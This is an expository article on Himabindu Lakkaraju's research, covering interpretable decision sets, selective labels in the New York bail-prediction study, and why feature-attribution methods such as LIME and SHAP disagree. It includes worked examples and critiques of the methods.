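# Himabindu Lakkaraju and the AI4LIFE group at Harvard

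## Stanford, 2012–2018: models that people can read

Himabindu Lakkaraju is an assistant professor at Harvard, with posts in the business school and the computer science department. Lakkaraju leads AI4LIFE, a group of postdocs and students who study whether people can understand machine-learning models and when to rely on them. Lakkaraju calls the field "trustworthy and regulatable AI" and includes interpretability, fairness, privacy, robustness and reasoning in it. Much of the group's recent work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Lakkaraju's earlier work, from a doctorate at Stanford, concerned much smaller models meant to help judges, doctors and school officials make decisions.

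Lakkaraju studied for a master's degree at the Indian Institute of Science from 2008 to 2010, with a thesis under Chiranjib Bhattacharyya on the sentiments customers express in product reviews, and then spent two years at IBM Research in India. In September 2012 Lakkaraju began a doctorate at Stanford under Jure Leskovec. The first papers there still dealt with social media, including one on how a post's title affects its popularity. The subject changed after Lakkaraju spent the summer of 2014 at the University of Chicago as a Data Science for Social Good fellow. In 2015 Lakkaraju and colleagues from that programme published two papers on finding school students at risk of not graduating on time.

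Lakkaraju's doctoral thesis, *Human-centric machine learning* (2018), describes three obstacles to using machine learning for high-stakes decisions. First, courts and hospitals see only the outcomes of the decisions they actually made, a problem that led to a well-known study of bail. Second, their data contain selection biases and hidden confounding factors. Third, most models are built only for accuracy, so the people who are supposed to use them can neither understand nor trust them. Cynthia Rudin, one of the thesis advisers, had helped invent the readable model that was the main competing model in Lakkaraju's own work on the third obstacle.

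### Readable models and black boxes

Most of this work uses tabular data, meaning data in rows and columns. A court's table might have one row per defendant, with columns for age, current charge, prior arrests and, last, what happened after release. A learning algorithm finds patterns that connect the other columns to the last one and produces a model that can predict the last column for a new defendant.

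Whether a judge can follow the prediction depends on the kind of model. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, and nobody can trace a prediction through fifty trees by eye. It is therefore a black-box model, meaning one whose workings its users cannot see or cannot follow. A handful of rules such as "if the defendant is under 25 and has three prior arrests, predict a missed court date" is an inherently interpretable model, because a person can read it directly. To understand the random forest's prediction, the judge would need a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model is trained. The explanation might be that prior arrests mattered most, but this could be wrong about the forest. The rules don't need a separate explanation because the judge can read how they produce the prediction.

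### Decision sets and decision lists

In *Interpretable Decision Sets* (2016), Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec argued that a model can consist entirely of rules and still be hard to read. They criticized decision lists, which are chains of rules joined by "else if". Each rule in such a list applies only to cases that no earlier rule caught, so the unstated conditions accumulate with each line. In one of their examples, which an algorithm learned from medical records, the third line predicts diabetes for patients aged 60 or over with a body-mass index of at least 0.2 (the index is evidently on a rescaled range). Because of the first two lines, this prediction applies only to patients who are also not at risk of depression and are not smokers with a respiratory illness.

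A decision set has no "else", so each rule applies on its own and the order of the rules makes no difference. Lakkaraju and colleagues learned seven such rules from the same records. One predicts lung cancer for smokers aged 50 or over with a respiratory illness, another depression for people who are at risk of it and have had it before, and a third diabetes for smokers aged 60 or over with a body-mass index of at least 0.2.

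A rule is a pair (s, c), where s is one or more conditions joined by "and", and c is the class to predict. If a case satisfies exactly one rule, it gets that rule's class. If it satisfies none, it gets a default class, which in the experiments was the most common one. If it satisfies several, a tie-break decides between them, which in the experiments meant using the rule with the best F1 score on the training data. F1 combines how often a rule is right with how many of the relevant cases it finds.

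The tie-break can make a decision set harder to read. For a 62-year-old smoker with a respiratory illness and a body-mass index of 0.3, the lung cancer rule and the diabetes rule both apply, and a reader cannot tell which one determines the prediction without knowing their F1 scores. The decision list diagnoses the same patient with lung cancer at its first line. Decision sets are therefore easier to read only to the extent that their rules don't overlap, so the learning method has to limit overlap.

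### How the method chooses its rules

The method starts with a large pool S of candidate conditions, namely every combination that holds for at least 1% of the rows. It then picks a small set of rules R from the possible pairings of conditions and classes. Four quantities describe how readable R is:

- size(R) is the number of rules.
- length(r) is the number of conditions in rule r.
- cover(r) is the set of rows that satisfy the conditions of r, whatever their true class.
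- overlap(r, r′) is the set of rows that both rules cover, cover(r) ∩ cover(r′).

The algorithm looks for the R that maximises a weighted sum, λ₁f₁(R) + … + λ₇f₇(R). With N for the number of rows, the seven terms are:

- f₁ = |S| − size(R), which favours few rules.
- f₂ = Lmax·|S| − the total length of the rules, which favours short ones (Lmax is the longest possible rule).
- f₃ = N·|S|² − the total overlap between rules that predict the same class.
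- f₄ = N·|S|² − the total overlap between rules that predict different classes.
- f₅ = the number of classes with at least one rule, so that rare diseases get a description too.
- f₆ = N·|S| − the number of rows that each rule gets wrong, summed over the rules. This is the precision term.
- f₇ = the number of rows that at least one rule gets right. This is the recall term.

Lakkaraju and colleagues chose the weights by testing different values on 5% of the data. They kept the weights that gave the best predictions with at most 15 rules, at most 10% overlap and at most 15% of rows without a rule.

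Finding the exact best set is intractable for large pools, but the sum is submodular, meaning it has diminishing returns. If a rule correctly covers 100 patients, adding it to an empty set raises f₇ by 100. If other rules already cover 80 of those patients, adding it raises f₇ by only 20. Overlap also reduces a new rule's contribution more in a larger set, because there are more rules it can overlap with. The other terms, for length, size and errors, change by a fixed amount per rule, which submodularity also allows.

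Smooth local search is a known algorithm for sums like this. It repeatedly estimates how much each candidate rule would raise or lower the score, adds the helpful rules and removes the harmful ones, and finally draws a random sample that depends on the result. The better answer from two runs with different settings scores, on average, at least about 2/5 of the best possible score.

This guarantee applies to the score, not to accuracy, and the large constants in the formula make it very weak. An empty set of rules already gets the full value of f₁, f₂, f₃, f₄ and f₆. With equal weights and 100 candidates, the two overlap terms give it 20,000·N points, while the two terms it misses are worth barely more than N in total. The empty set therefore scores over 99.9% of the optimum. Unless the weight on f₇ is enormous, guaranteeing 40% of the optimum rules out almost no rule sets, so the evidence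 for the method has to come from experiments.

### Accuracy

The experiments used three datasets: 86,152 defendants released on bail (with four possible outcomes, from no trouble to a violent crime), 21,713 school students (who graduated on time, graduated late or dropped out) and 150,743 patients with one of six diseases. Lakkaraju and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the percentage chance that a model ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it. A perfect model scores 100, and random guessing scores 50.

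| Method | Bail | Students | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision sets | 69.78 | 75.12 | 61.19 |
| Bayesian decision lists | 67.18 | 72.54 | 59.18 |
| CBA (rule lists built for accuracy) | 70.68 | 76.02 | 63.03 |
| CN2 (an older rule learner) | 71.02 | 76.36 | 64.78 |
| Single decision tree | 70.08 | 75.31 | 63.28 |
| Random forest, 50 trees | 70.87 | 77.12 | 63.92 |
| Gradient boosting, 50 trees | 71.23 | 77.18 | 64.21 |
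| Logistic regression | 66.39 | 73.76 | 60.02 |

Decision sets outperform the Bayesian lists on all three datasets. They come within about two points of the best black box on bail and school outcomes, but trail it by more on the medical data. The black boxes do little better than a single tree on any of the datasets, which makes the comparison less demanding than it looks. The results are good evidence that readable models lose little performance when there is little to gain from complexity, but they don't show how much is lost on problems where complex models have a big lead.

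Even here, favouring few and short rules lowered performance somewhat. When Lakkaraju and colleagues removed the two terms that do this, the medical AUC rose from 61.19 to 63.64 and the average rule grew from 3.2 conditions to 6.9. With those terms, the method described all six diseases in 12 short rules. CN2 used 38 rules with nearly ten conditions each, and the Bayesian list had 11 rules but none for two rare blood cancers.

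### What readers made of the rules

To test whether people understood the models, Lakkaraju and colleagues recruited 47 students from a data mining course at Stanford. Each student saw either the decision set or a Bayesian decision list for the medical data. Ten true-or-false questions gave some facts about a patient and asked whether these were enough to be sure the patient had a particular disease. Two more questions asked for a written description of all the patients the model would assign to a given disease.

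Readers of the set answered 97% of the true-or-false questions correctly and readers of the list 82%, a difference the paper reports as 17% higher accuracy. Readers of the set were also 22% faster, taking 28 seconds against 36. The gap was much larger on the written task, where 81% of descriptions were correct with the set and 17% with the list. Correct descriptions of the set also used 74% fewer words and took 71% less time. People who read the list tended to forget the "else" and describe each rule as if it stood alone.

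I̶t is the accuracy gap that deserves weight here.

The figures for time and length cover only the descriptions that both graders marked correct. If the students were split evenly between the two models, about eight of these came from the list group. A correct description of a list also has to state all the earlier rules that did not apply, so it was bound to be longer. The readers were students who already knew formal logic, not doctors or judges.

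A bigger limit is that some cases are not settled by any single rule. Across the three datasets, the default or the tie-break decided between 14% and 22% of cases, and reading the rules one at a time does not give the model's answer for those cases.

Other researchers have also had trouble running the method. Filip and Kliegr (2019), in *PyIDS*, rewrote it because the original code was slow and had no function for making predictions. Their version was up to several orders of magnitude faster but still could not handle public datasets as large as those in the 2016 paper, where Lakkaraju and colleagues had reported learning from hundreds of thousands of rows in a few minutes. Filip and Kliegr called the discrepancy "contrary to expectations" but did not identify its cause, and they could not rerun the original experiments because the datasets are not public. They also found that repeated runs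 of smooth local search could return quite different rules, which is a drawback in a model meant to show a doctor what the patterns are.

### From readable models to explanations

Lakkaraju was an intern at Microsoft Research in 2016 and returned as a visitor in 2017. Many organisations were adopting models too complex to read, some of them proprietary. In *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (2017), Lakkaraju, Ece Kamar and Rich Caruana of Microsoft, and Leskovec used decision sets to imitate such models rather than replace them. Their method, BETA, uses the black box's predictions as labels, whereas the 2016 method used the true outcomes.

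BETA's rules have two levels. An outer condition picks out a group, such as men under 50, and inner rules describe what the black box predicts for that group. One inner rule, for example, predicts depression if the patient has a history of depression along with insomnia, melancholy and tiredness. The objective again rewards short rules, wide coverage and little overlap, but its accuracy term now counts disagreements with the black box. *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) presents a successor, MUSE, with the same design. With either method, a doctor who cares about exercise and smoking can ask for groups defined by those features.

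Both papers guarantee about 1/5 of the optimum, but the proof has a gap. It requires every limit on the rule set to be a matroid, and in a matroid a smaller permitted set can always gain some rule from a larger one and still be permitted. The cap on the number of groups doesn't meet this condition. If the cap is five, a set of five rules for five different groups is permitted, and so is a set of six rules that all concern a sixth group, but adding any of the six to the five would exceed the cap.

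The main test used a five-layer neural network that predicted depression from about 33,000 health records. With an average of ten conditions per rule, BETA's rules agreed with the network on about 85% of patients, while rival methods needed at least twenty conditions to match that. The 2019 paper gives BETA's figure as about 80%. In a study with 33 participants, people who saw the two-level rules answered 94.5% of questions correctly, against 89.2% with an ordinary decision set and 83.7% with a decision list. Another 11 people, who saw rules tailored to each question, answered 98.3% correctly in half the time.

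The groups were small, about 11 people for each kind of explanation. The scores measure how well people understood the rules, not the network. Lakkaraju and colleagues marked each answer against the explanation, so a participant could get full marks for a patient even if the network had predicted the opposite.

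## Selective labels and the bail study, 2015–2018

The bail records behind Lakkaraju's decision sets covered only defendants whom a judge had released. A court can learn whether defendants will skip a hearing only if a judge releases them, so it has no outcome for those who stayed in jail. Such data have selective labels, meaning that an earlier human decision determines which cases have a recorded outcome. Lenders have the same problem, since they see repayment only on loans they made, and so do hospitals, which have test results only for patients a doctor chose to test.

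This matters most when someone asks whether a model would make better decisions than the judge. The records show how a person behaved if the model would have jailed them but the judge released them, but not how someone the judge jailed would have behaved if released, as the model would have recommended. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this problem as a graduate student advising a microlending company. Checking a model was easy where it was stricter than the loan officers but impossible where it was more generous, which was where the company hoped to expand.

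### Filling in the missing outcomes

One remedy is to impute the missing outcomes by assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same recorded traits. This assumption can be wrong because judges also see things that are not in the data.

Suppose 40 defendants look identical in the data, with the same age, the same charge and no prior arrests. The judge releases 30 who came to court with a relative or an employer, and jails the 10 who came alone. Three of the 30 miss their hearing. Imputation applies the same 10% rate to the jailed defendants, which adds one missed hearing if they had been released. But if coming alone is a warning sign, perhaps six of the 10 would have missed it. An evaluation of a model that recommends releasing all 40 would then count four missed hearings when there would have been nine.

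Imputing outcomes means assuming that what the judge saw in the courtroom had no predictive value, which is a large part of what the comparison was meant to test. The assumption could still be right, since judges may react to a defendant's manner or clothes when these predict nothing. The imputed figure would then be about correct, but one judge's records aren't enough to tell whether the assumption holds.

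### Contraction

*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju, the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg, Leskovec, and the economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan, proposed a comparison that fills in no missing outcomes. The method, contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others:

1. Take all n cases of the judge with the highest release rate. The defendants whom this judge jailed stay jailed throughout.
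2. Rank the released defendants by the model's estimate of their risk.
3. Starting with the riskiest, move them to jail on paper until only a target share r of the n defendants is still free.
4. Count the failures among those still free and divide by n. This is the model's failure rate at release rate r.
5. Compare it with the failure rate of a stricter judge who releases the same share.

The failure rate is the number of missed hearings divided by the number of cases heard, including those in which the defendant was jailed, so any judge can lower it by jailing more people. Holding the release rate fixed keeps a judge from appearing more skilled just by being stricter.

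Suppose the most lenient judge hears 100 cases and releases 90 defendants, of whom 18 fail to appear. A stricter judge hears 100 similar cases and releases 70, of whom 12 fail to appear, for a failure rate of 12% of all cases heard. To test a model at a 70% release rate, we take the lenient judge's 90 and remove the 20 whom the model ranks riskiest. If 10 of those 20 failed to appear, 8 failures remain among the other 70. The model's failure rate is then 8%, four points below the stricter judge's, and it uses only outcomes the court recorded.

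The comparison depends on courts assigning cases as if at random. If the lenient judge mostly hears shoplifting cases and the strict one robberies, the 8% and the 12% describe different kinds of defendant. Judges must also differ in leniency, or there would be nobody to remove. Contraction can't evaluate a policy more lenient than the most lenient judge. At a 95% release rate, the model would have to free five of the 10 people that judge jailed, and nobody knows what they would have done if released.

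Even the 8% isn't entirely the model's result, because the lenient judge chose the first 10 people to jail. Suppose the model, choosing 30 people to jail from the full 100, would have picked only four of those 10. It would then release the other six, along with 64 of the judge's 90. If seven of the 64 failed, the model's own failure rate could be anywhere from 7% to 13%, depending on how many of the six would fail. A rate of 13% would be worse than the stricter judge's 12%. Contraction is therefore most informative about a model that largely agrees with the lenient judge about whom to jail. For other models, it measures how well they would work as a second filter after that judge.

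The paper's experiments used real records from health care, insurance and criminal justice. The same five researchers then studied a much larger set of bail decisions.

### Bail decisions in New York City

They published the results as *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2018. That paper lists its authors alphabetically, as economists usually do, so the order doesn't indicate who did what. The contraction paper lists Lakkaraju first, out of alphabetical order, and in computer science the first author is usually the main contributor.

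The study covered 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013 whose cases required a decision about release before trial. Judges released about 74% of them, and about 15% of those released failed to appear in court. New York law required judges to consider only the risk of failure to appear, so the study used that as its main measure of "crime". Its headline reductions in crime are therefore reductions in missed court dates.

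The prediction model used gradient-boosted trees, a black-box method that adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. Its inputs were the defendant's current charge, criminal record and age, but not race or sex.

Some of the strongest evidence against the judges does not depend on imputation. Judges released 48.5% of the 1% of defendants whom the model ranked riskiest. Of those released, 56.3% failed to appear, and police rearrested 62.7%. If the judges had been using valuable private information, they should have released the safer defendants in this group, yet more than half of those they released missed court.

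The study also used differences in leniency, much as contraction does. Kleinberg and colleagues grouped judges into fifths by release rate, comparing judges who worked in the same borough at similar times and so drew similar cases. They then looked at the extra people stricter judges jailed, beyond those the most lenient judges would have jailed. These extra people came from all over the risk distribution. If strict judges simply set a lower bar for risk, they would have been the riskiest of those whom lenient judges release. By following the model's ranking, the stricter judges could have achieved the same fall in missed hearings while jailing only 48.2% as many extra people, or a 75.8% larger fall while jailing the same number.

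The best-known figures come from a simulation in which the model's ranking replaces the judges altogether:

| Simulated policy in New York City | Result |
|---|---|
| Jail as many people as the judges did | 24.7% fewer failures to appear |
| Accept as many failures to appear as the judges did | 41.9% fewer people in jail |

The 24.7% reduction is a fall from roughly 11.3 to 8.5 missed appearances per 100 defendants, counting those in jail. The 41.9% reduction would cut the share in jail from about 26% to about 15%. Both results depend on imputation, because the ranking would release some people whom the judges jailed. The comparison with stricter judges does not need imputation and supports the same conclusion, so the claim that the model ranks risk better than judges do is better supported than the exact percentages.

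Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict what the judges would decide. Following its predictions would have led to fewer missed hearings than the judges' actual decisions did. This suggests that, on balance, what the judges saw beyond the data added more noise than useful information to their decisions. In a second dataset, of 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large urban counties, the simulated gains were smaller, at 18.8% less crime with jailing held constant or 24.5% less jailing with crime held constant.

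By itself, the ranking would have slightly raised the share of Black and Hispanic defendants among those jailed, from 89% under the judges to about 90%. When Kleinberg and colleagues required equal release rates for all racial groups, missed appearances still fell by 23.0%. The requirement gave up little of the reduction, but a policy would have to impose it deliberately, since leaving race out of the inputs did not equalize release rates.

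### Objections to the bail study

A judge may release a risky defendant because the defendant has a sick child or a job to lose, or because the judge worries more about violence than about missed hearings. If the score leaves out something the judge values, the model can look better than the judge, an error that Kleinberg and colleagues call "omitted payoff bias." They checked other outcomes and found that the simulated policy could reduce every category of crime they examined, including violent crime. The equal-release result addresses the same concern for a judge who cares about racial disparities. But neither check covers aims that the data don't record, such as keeping a parent at home, so some decisions that the study counts as errors could be deliberate acts of mercy.

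Arrest data are a further worry. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* cites evidence that arrests differ systematically from actual offending. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents will look more dangerous than equally law-abiding people elsewhere. The main New York result is less exposed to this problem than most crime prediction, because it concerns failure to appear, which the court records directly. The results for re-arrest and violent crime are fully exposed, and the ranking is partly exposed because the model's inputs include prior arrests.

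A simulation also can't show what happens when a judge receives a score but can ignore it, which requires an experiment in a working court.

### A randomized trial in Wisconsin

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed such an experiment from Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing there, a judge chooses between cash bail and a "signature bond", which releases the defendant without a deposit. In randomly selected cases, the judge received the Public Safety Assessment, which uses age and criminal history to score the risks of a missed appearance, a new crime and a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns these scores into a recommendation.

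The researchers distinguished two kinds of error: giving a signature bond to someone who then missed court or offended, and setting cash bail for someone who would have done neither on a signature bond. Selective labels hide the second kind, since nobody sees how a person given cash bail would have behaved without it. Randomization lets researchers measure the change in these hidden errors, even though their total remains unknown.

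Suppose each arm of a trial has 100 cases. Without the tool, the judge gives 70 signature bonds and 12 of those people cause trouble, so 58 don't. With the tool, the judge gives 75 and 13 cause trouble, so 62 don't. Because the assignment was random, both arms should contain about the same number of people who would behave well on a signature bond. The judge using the tool therefore made four fewer unnecessary cash bail decisions, but one more release went wrong. The total number of unnecessary decisions is unknown, but the comparison doesn't need it. As D’Amour points out, the result is a weighted combination of the changes in the release rate and the failure rate, the same two quantities that the 2017 paper used. In the new framework, the trade-off between them depends on how bad an unnecessary cash bail decision is considered relative to a release that goes wrong.

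In the interim data from Dane County, the recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, and the overall error rate was unchanged. The judge went against the tool's recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases. Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by only about 5.6 percentage points. Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that following the tool alone would have produced worse decisions than the judge's, with more unnecessary cash bail. A large language model deciding alone also did worse than the judge.

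These last two comparisons are harder because neither system decided a case. Where the judge imposed cash bail and the tool would have given a signature bond, the outcome is missing, so the data give only a range for the tool's performance. The six unknown defendants in the contraction example posed the same problem. Contraction relies on the most lenient decision-maker, but the newer method gets a narrower range by using both arms of the trial.

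In a version of D'Amour's lending case with invented numbers, a model would approve 80 of 100 applicants. Lenient loan officers approve 60 of those 80, of whom 40 repay and 20 default, so 20 outcomes are unknown. In a second, similar group, more careful officers approve 50 of the model's 80, of whom 46 repay and 4 default, so 30 are unknown. Because random assignment makes the groups comparable, the model's 80 must include at least 46 who would repay and at least 20 who would default. Nobody can do both, so only 14 outcomes remain unknown. In the Wisconsin data, the ranges were narrow enough to conclude that the judge did better than the tool.

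That finding doesn't refute the New York study, which tested something different. In New York, the researchers trained a flexible model on local cases and compared it with judges at equal release rates. The Dane County tool was a simple scoring system with its own level of strictness, and it tended to be harsher than the judge when they disagreed. A harsher rule will impose more unnecessary cash bail even if it ranks people well. The trial does show how little of a simulated gain may survive in practice. Agreement rose by less than six points, so even an excellent ranking would have changed few decisions.

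### Working from records alone

Most courts and lenders have no randomized trial, only records of past decisions. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) also compares judges, but describes earlier uses of this idea as largely heuristic. It treats the assignment of a judge as an instrumental variable, a standard tool for inferring causes from data without an experiment. The assignment must affect who goes free, which it does if judges differ in leniency even for defendants who look alike on paper. It must also be unrelated to defendants' hidden traits, which random assignment ensures. Stating these conditions lets researchers work out what they can and cannot learn from a set of judges.

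*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) uses cases on which experts consistently agree, whereas contraction learns from cases on which judges differ. Standard corrections for biased samples give more weight to under-represented cases, but if no judge ever releases a certain kind of defendant, there are no outcomes to reweight. The paper proposes adding such cases to the training data with the outcome that the experts' agreement implies. This is reasonable if the experts agree because they are right, but if they agree because they share a prejudice, the model will learn that prejudice from the added cases.

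A more cautious option is to state how wrong the imputation could be. In *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) limit how far outcomes may differ between accepted and refused people who look the same in the data, and calculate the range of results this limit allows. In the example of the 40 defendants, an analyst might allow the 10 who came alone to be up to six times as likely to miss court as the others. The model's four failures then become a range that includes nine. Choosing the limit still requires judgement, but readers can see the limit and dispute it.

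*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies the best available trade-offs between fairness and accuracy. When judges see more than the data contain, it can determine these trade-offs only partly, and only for certain ways of scoring errors. Its exact results still require the strong assumptions that, among people with the same recorded traits, selection is unrelated to the outcome, and that every kind of person has some chance of selection. The judge's private information makes the first assumption doubtful.

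All these methods start from decisions that people made. When a model makes the decisions instead, it determines which outcomes its owner will see. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies this situation for models that also change people's behaviour, as when loan applicants adapt to a lender's published scoring rule. In each round, the lender publishes a model, accepts applicants who score above a threshold and learns only whether those applicants repay. To choose the next model, the lender needs to know how each candidate would perform on everyone who applies, but the simplest approach uses only the applicants whom the current model accepted. If the current model wrongly rejects a group of people who would repay, the new data will contain no repayments from them that could correct the error.

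## Harvard, 2018–2022: founding the group and testing explanations

Lakkaraju came to Harvard as a postdoctoral fellow in November 2018 and became an assistant professor, based in the Business School, in January 2020. Neither Lakkaraju's CV nor the homepage gives a founding date for AI4LIFE. The earliest date attached to the name is 2021, in a timeline on the website History of Data Science.

In 2019 Lakkaraju began teaching a course on explainable AI, which was the first full course on the subject, according to the CV. In 2020 Lakkaraju co-founded the Trustworthy ML Initiative, which shares learning resources and promotes work by under-represented researchers. The largest grants of these years came from Google ($600,000 from 2020), Harvard's D^3 Institute ($600,000 from 2022) and the National Science Foundation ($450,000 from 2020, and another $375,000 jointly with Amazon from 2021). In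 2021 and 2022 Lakkaraju advised Fiddler AI, a company that sells tools for monitoring and explaining models.

Chirag Agarwal, a postdoc, was first author of the group's benchmark for explanations and later became an assistant professor at the University of Virginia. Suraj Srinivas, another postdoc, worked on the theory of explanations with the doctoral student Tessa Han. Srinivas then joined Bosch, and Han went to Harvard Medical School. Satyapriya Krishna, also a doctoral student, shared first authorship with Han on a study of conflicting explanations and later joined Amazon. The postdoc Jiaqi Ma worked with Krishna on reconciling people's right to an explanation with their right to have their data deleted, and later became a professor at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. Dylan Slack collaborated from the University of California, Irvine. In 2020 he, Lakkaraju and others showed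 that post hoc explanations can mislead an auditor about a model. Slack later joined Google DeepMind.

### How LIME and SHAP score inputs

Those explanations were mostly feature attributions, which score how much each input contributed to a prediction. The two best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, don't need access to the model's internals. They make altered copies of a case, collect the model's prediction for each copy, and fit a simple linear formula to the results. In the basic version, an altered copy has some features replaced by a neutral value, such as the average. A feature's score is its coefficient in the formula.

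LIME gives the most weight to copies that closely resemble the original case. SHAP sets the weights so that the scores are Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for dividing a payout among players. Calculating a feature's Shapley value directly means switching the features on one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change in the prediction when that feature comes on.

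Suppose a lender's model starts from a 10% risk of default. It adds 40 points if the applicant has had a bankruptcy or a missed payment, with nothing extra for both, and 15 points for a low income. An applicant with all three gets 65%. The bankruptcy adds 40 points in the half of the possible orders where it comes before the missed payment and nothing in the other half, so its Shapley value averages out to 20. The missed payment also gets 20 and low income gets 15. The three values add up to the 55 points above the starting risk.

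LIME can put nearly all its weight on copies with a single feature switched off. Removing either the bankruptcy or the missed payment then changes nothing, because the other still triggers the 40 points. LIME therefore scores each of them 0 and low income 15. A loan officer would see low income as the least important factor in SHAP's explanation and the only one in LIME's, although neither method has made a mistake. With a broader weighting, LIME's scores would move towards SHAP's.

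### The disagreement problem

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied how often explanation methods disagree and what people do about it. They first interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

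The interviewees didn't mind if the scores differed, and 24 of the 25 thought scores from different methods weren't comparable. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the prediction. One interviewee described two explanations, one in which bankruptcy counted towards a loan denial and one in which it counted against it, and would have trusted the model only on the basis of the first.

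Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. Take two invented explanations of why a model rated a defendant high-risk:

| Position | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prior arrests (raises risk) | Prior arrests (lowers risk) |
| 2 | Age (raises risk) | Length of jail stay (raises risk) |
| 3 | Length of jail stay (raises risk) | Age (raises risk) |

Four of the measures compare the top k features, here with k = 3:

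- Feature agreement is the share of features that appear on both lists. All three do, so it is 1.
- Rank agreement also requires the same position. Only prior arrests qualifies, so it is 1/3.
- Sign agreement requires the same direction but not the same position. Age and length of stay qualify, so it is 2/3.
- Signed rank agreement requires both, and no feature qualifies, so it is 0.

The other two measures compare how the two explanations order any features the user cares about. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of pairs that both explanations put in the same order. Here it is 2/3, since only age and length of stay swap places. Spearman's rank correlation runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones, and here it is 0.5.

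The experiments used one dataset of news sentences, one of photographs and two of tabular data. The tabular datasets were German Credit, with 20 features for each of 1,000 loan applicants, and COMPAS, with seven features for each of 4,937 defendants. COMPAS is a commercial risk score, and the models learned to predict that score rather than whether the defendants reoffended.

Besides LIME and SHAP, the study tested four methods that use gradients, which measure how fast the prediction changes as a feature's value changes. Vanilla Gradients uses these rates directly, and SmoothGrad averages them over noisy copies of the input. Gradient × Input multiplies each rate by the feature's value. Integrated Gradients averages the rates along a path from a neutral input to the actual one, then multiplies each average by the feature's value.

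For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly reversed order (a negative correlation) for multiple defendants. Vanilla Gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input with Integrated Gradients, but methods from one of these two pairs disagreed with methods from the other. Disagreement was worse on news sentences, where most pairs of methods ranked the same word in the same position for under 10% of the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when they scored whole patches of an image (a rank correlation of 0.90), while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

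Feature agreement on COMPAS was among the higher results, but it is weak evidence that the methods agree. The study compared the top five of only seven features, and two random lists of five would share 71% of their entries on average. The results for order and direction are much better evidence.

### How people chose

In a second study, 25 people from universities and companies (the paper's introduction says 24) each looked at five pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network. They saw at least some disagreement in 96% of cases. Krishna and colleagues picked the pairs to show various levels of agreement, so this isn't an estimate of how common disagreement is. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose SHAP 66.7% of the time when it was in the pair, and Gradient × Input 7.0%.

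About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or publication date rather than the explanation on the screen. Another 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. In 32% of cases, people preferred the explanation that matched their intuition. This is risky when the aim is to find a model's faults, because a faithful explanation of a badly flawed model should look wrong. One participant recognized this and took an explanation that relied only on age and race as a possible sign of biased data.

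The paper's best-known figure is that 86% of responses described either arbitrary rules of thumb or no way to resolve disagreements. That is 12 of the 14 participants who had met the problem in their own work. Seven had personal rules and five had no answer, while the other two proposed measuring faithfulness. The sample is far too small to estimate a rate for the profession.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), by other researchers, proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more, by an adjustable amount. This would spare users some confusion, but agreement doesn't prove that the explanations are faithful, since two methods can share the same error.

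### One function, different neighbourhoods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, explained why the methods disagree. They showed that eight of them do the same thing, which is to approximate the black box near one case with a simpler function. Let f be the black box, x₀ the case and G the set of linear formulas. An explanation is then the formula

g* = arg min over g in G of the average of ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ), for ξ drawn from Z.

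Here ξ is a random change to the case, Z determines which changes are likely, and ℓ measures how badly g matches f after the change. Z is called the neighbourhood. The methods differ only in Z and ℓ:

| Change to the case | Methods | What the formula must match |
|---|---|---|
| Add random noise to the values | C-LIME (a variant of LIME) | Predictions |
| Add random noise to the values | SmoothGrad, Vanilla Gradients | Gradients |
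| Shrink all values together | Integrated Gradients, Gradient × Input | Gradients |
| Switch features off | LIME, SHAP, Occlusion (one feature at a time) | Predictions |

This explains why some pairs of methods agreed on COMPAS. SmoothGrad becomes Vanilla Gradients as the noise shrinks to zero, and Integrated Gradients becomes Gradient × Input as the input is shrunk less and less. It also explains the lender example, where LIME and SHAP gave different weights to the same altered copies.

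Han and colleagues also proved a "no free lunch" theorem. However accurate an explanation is in one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least as large as the best linear formula's worst error over all possible inputs. The proof finds an input where the explanation fails and builds a neighbourhood that includes it. That input could be nothing like the original case, so the theorem doesn't show that two methods will disagree about an ordinary loan applicant. The experiments are more informative, because the choice of test largely determined which methods did best. Methods that switch features off or shrink them did best when Han and colleagues tested explanations by setting features to zero, while SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients did best when they added noise instead.

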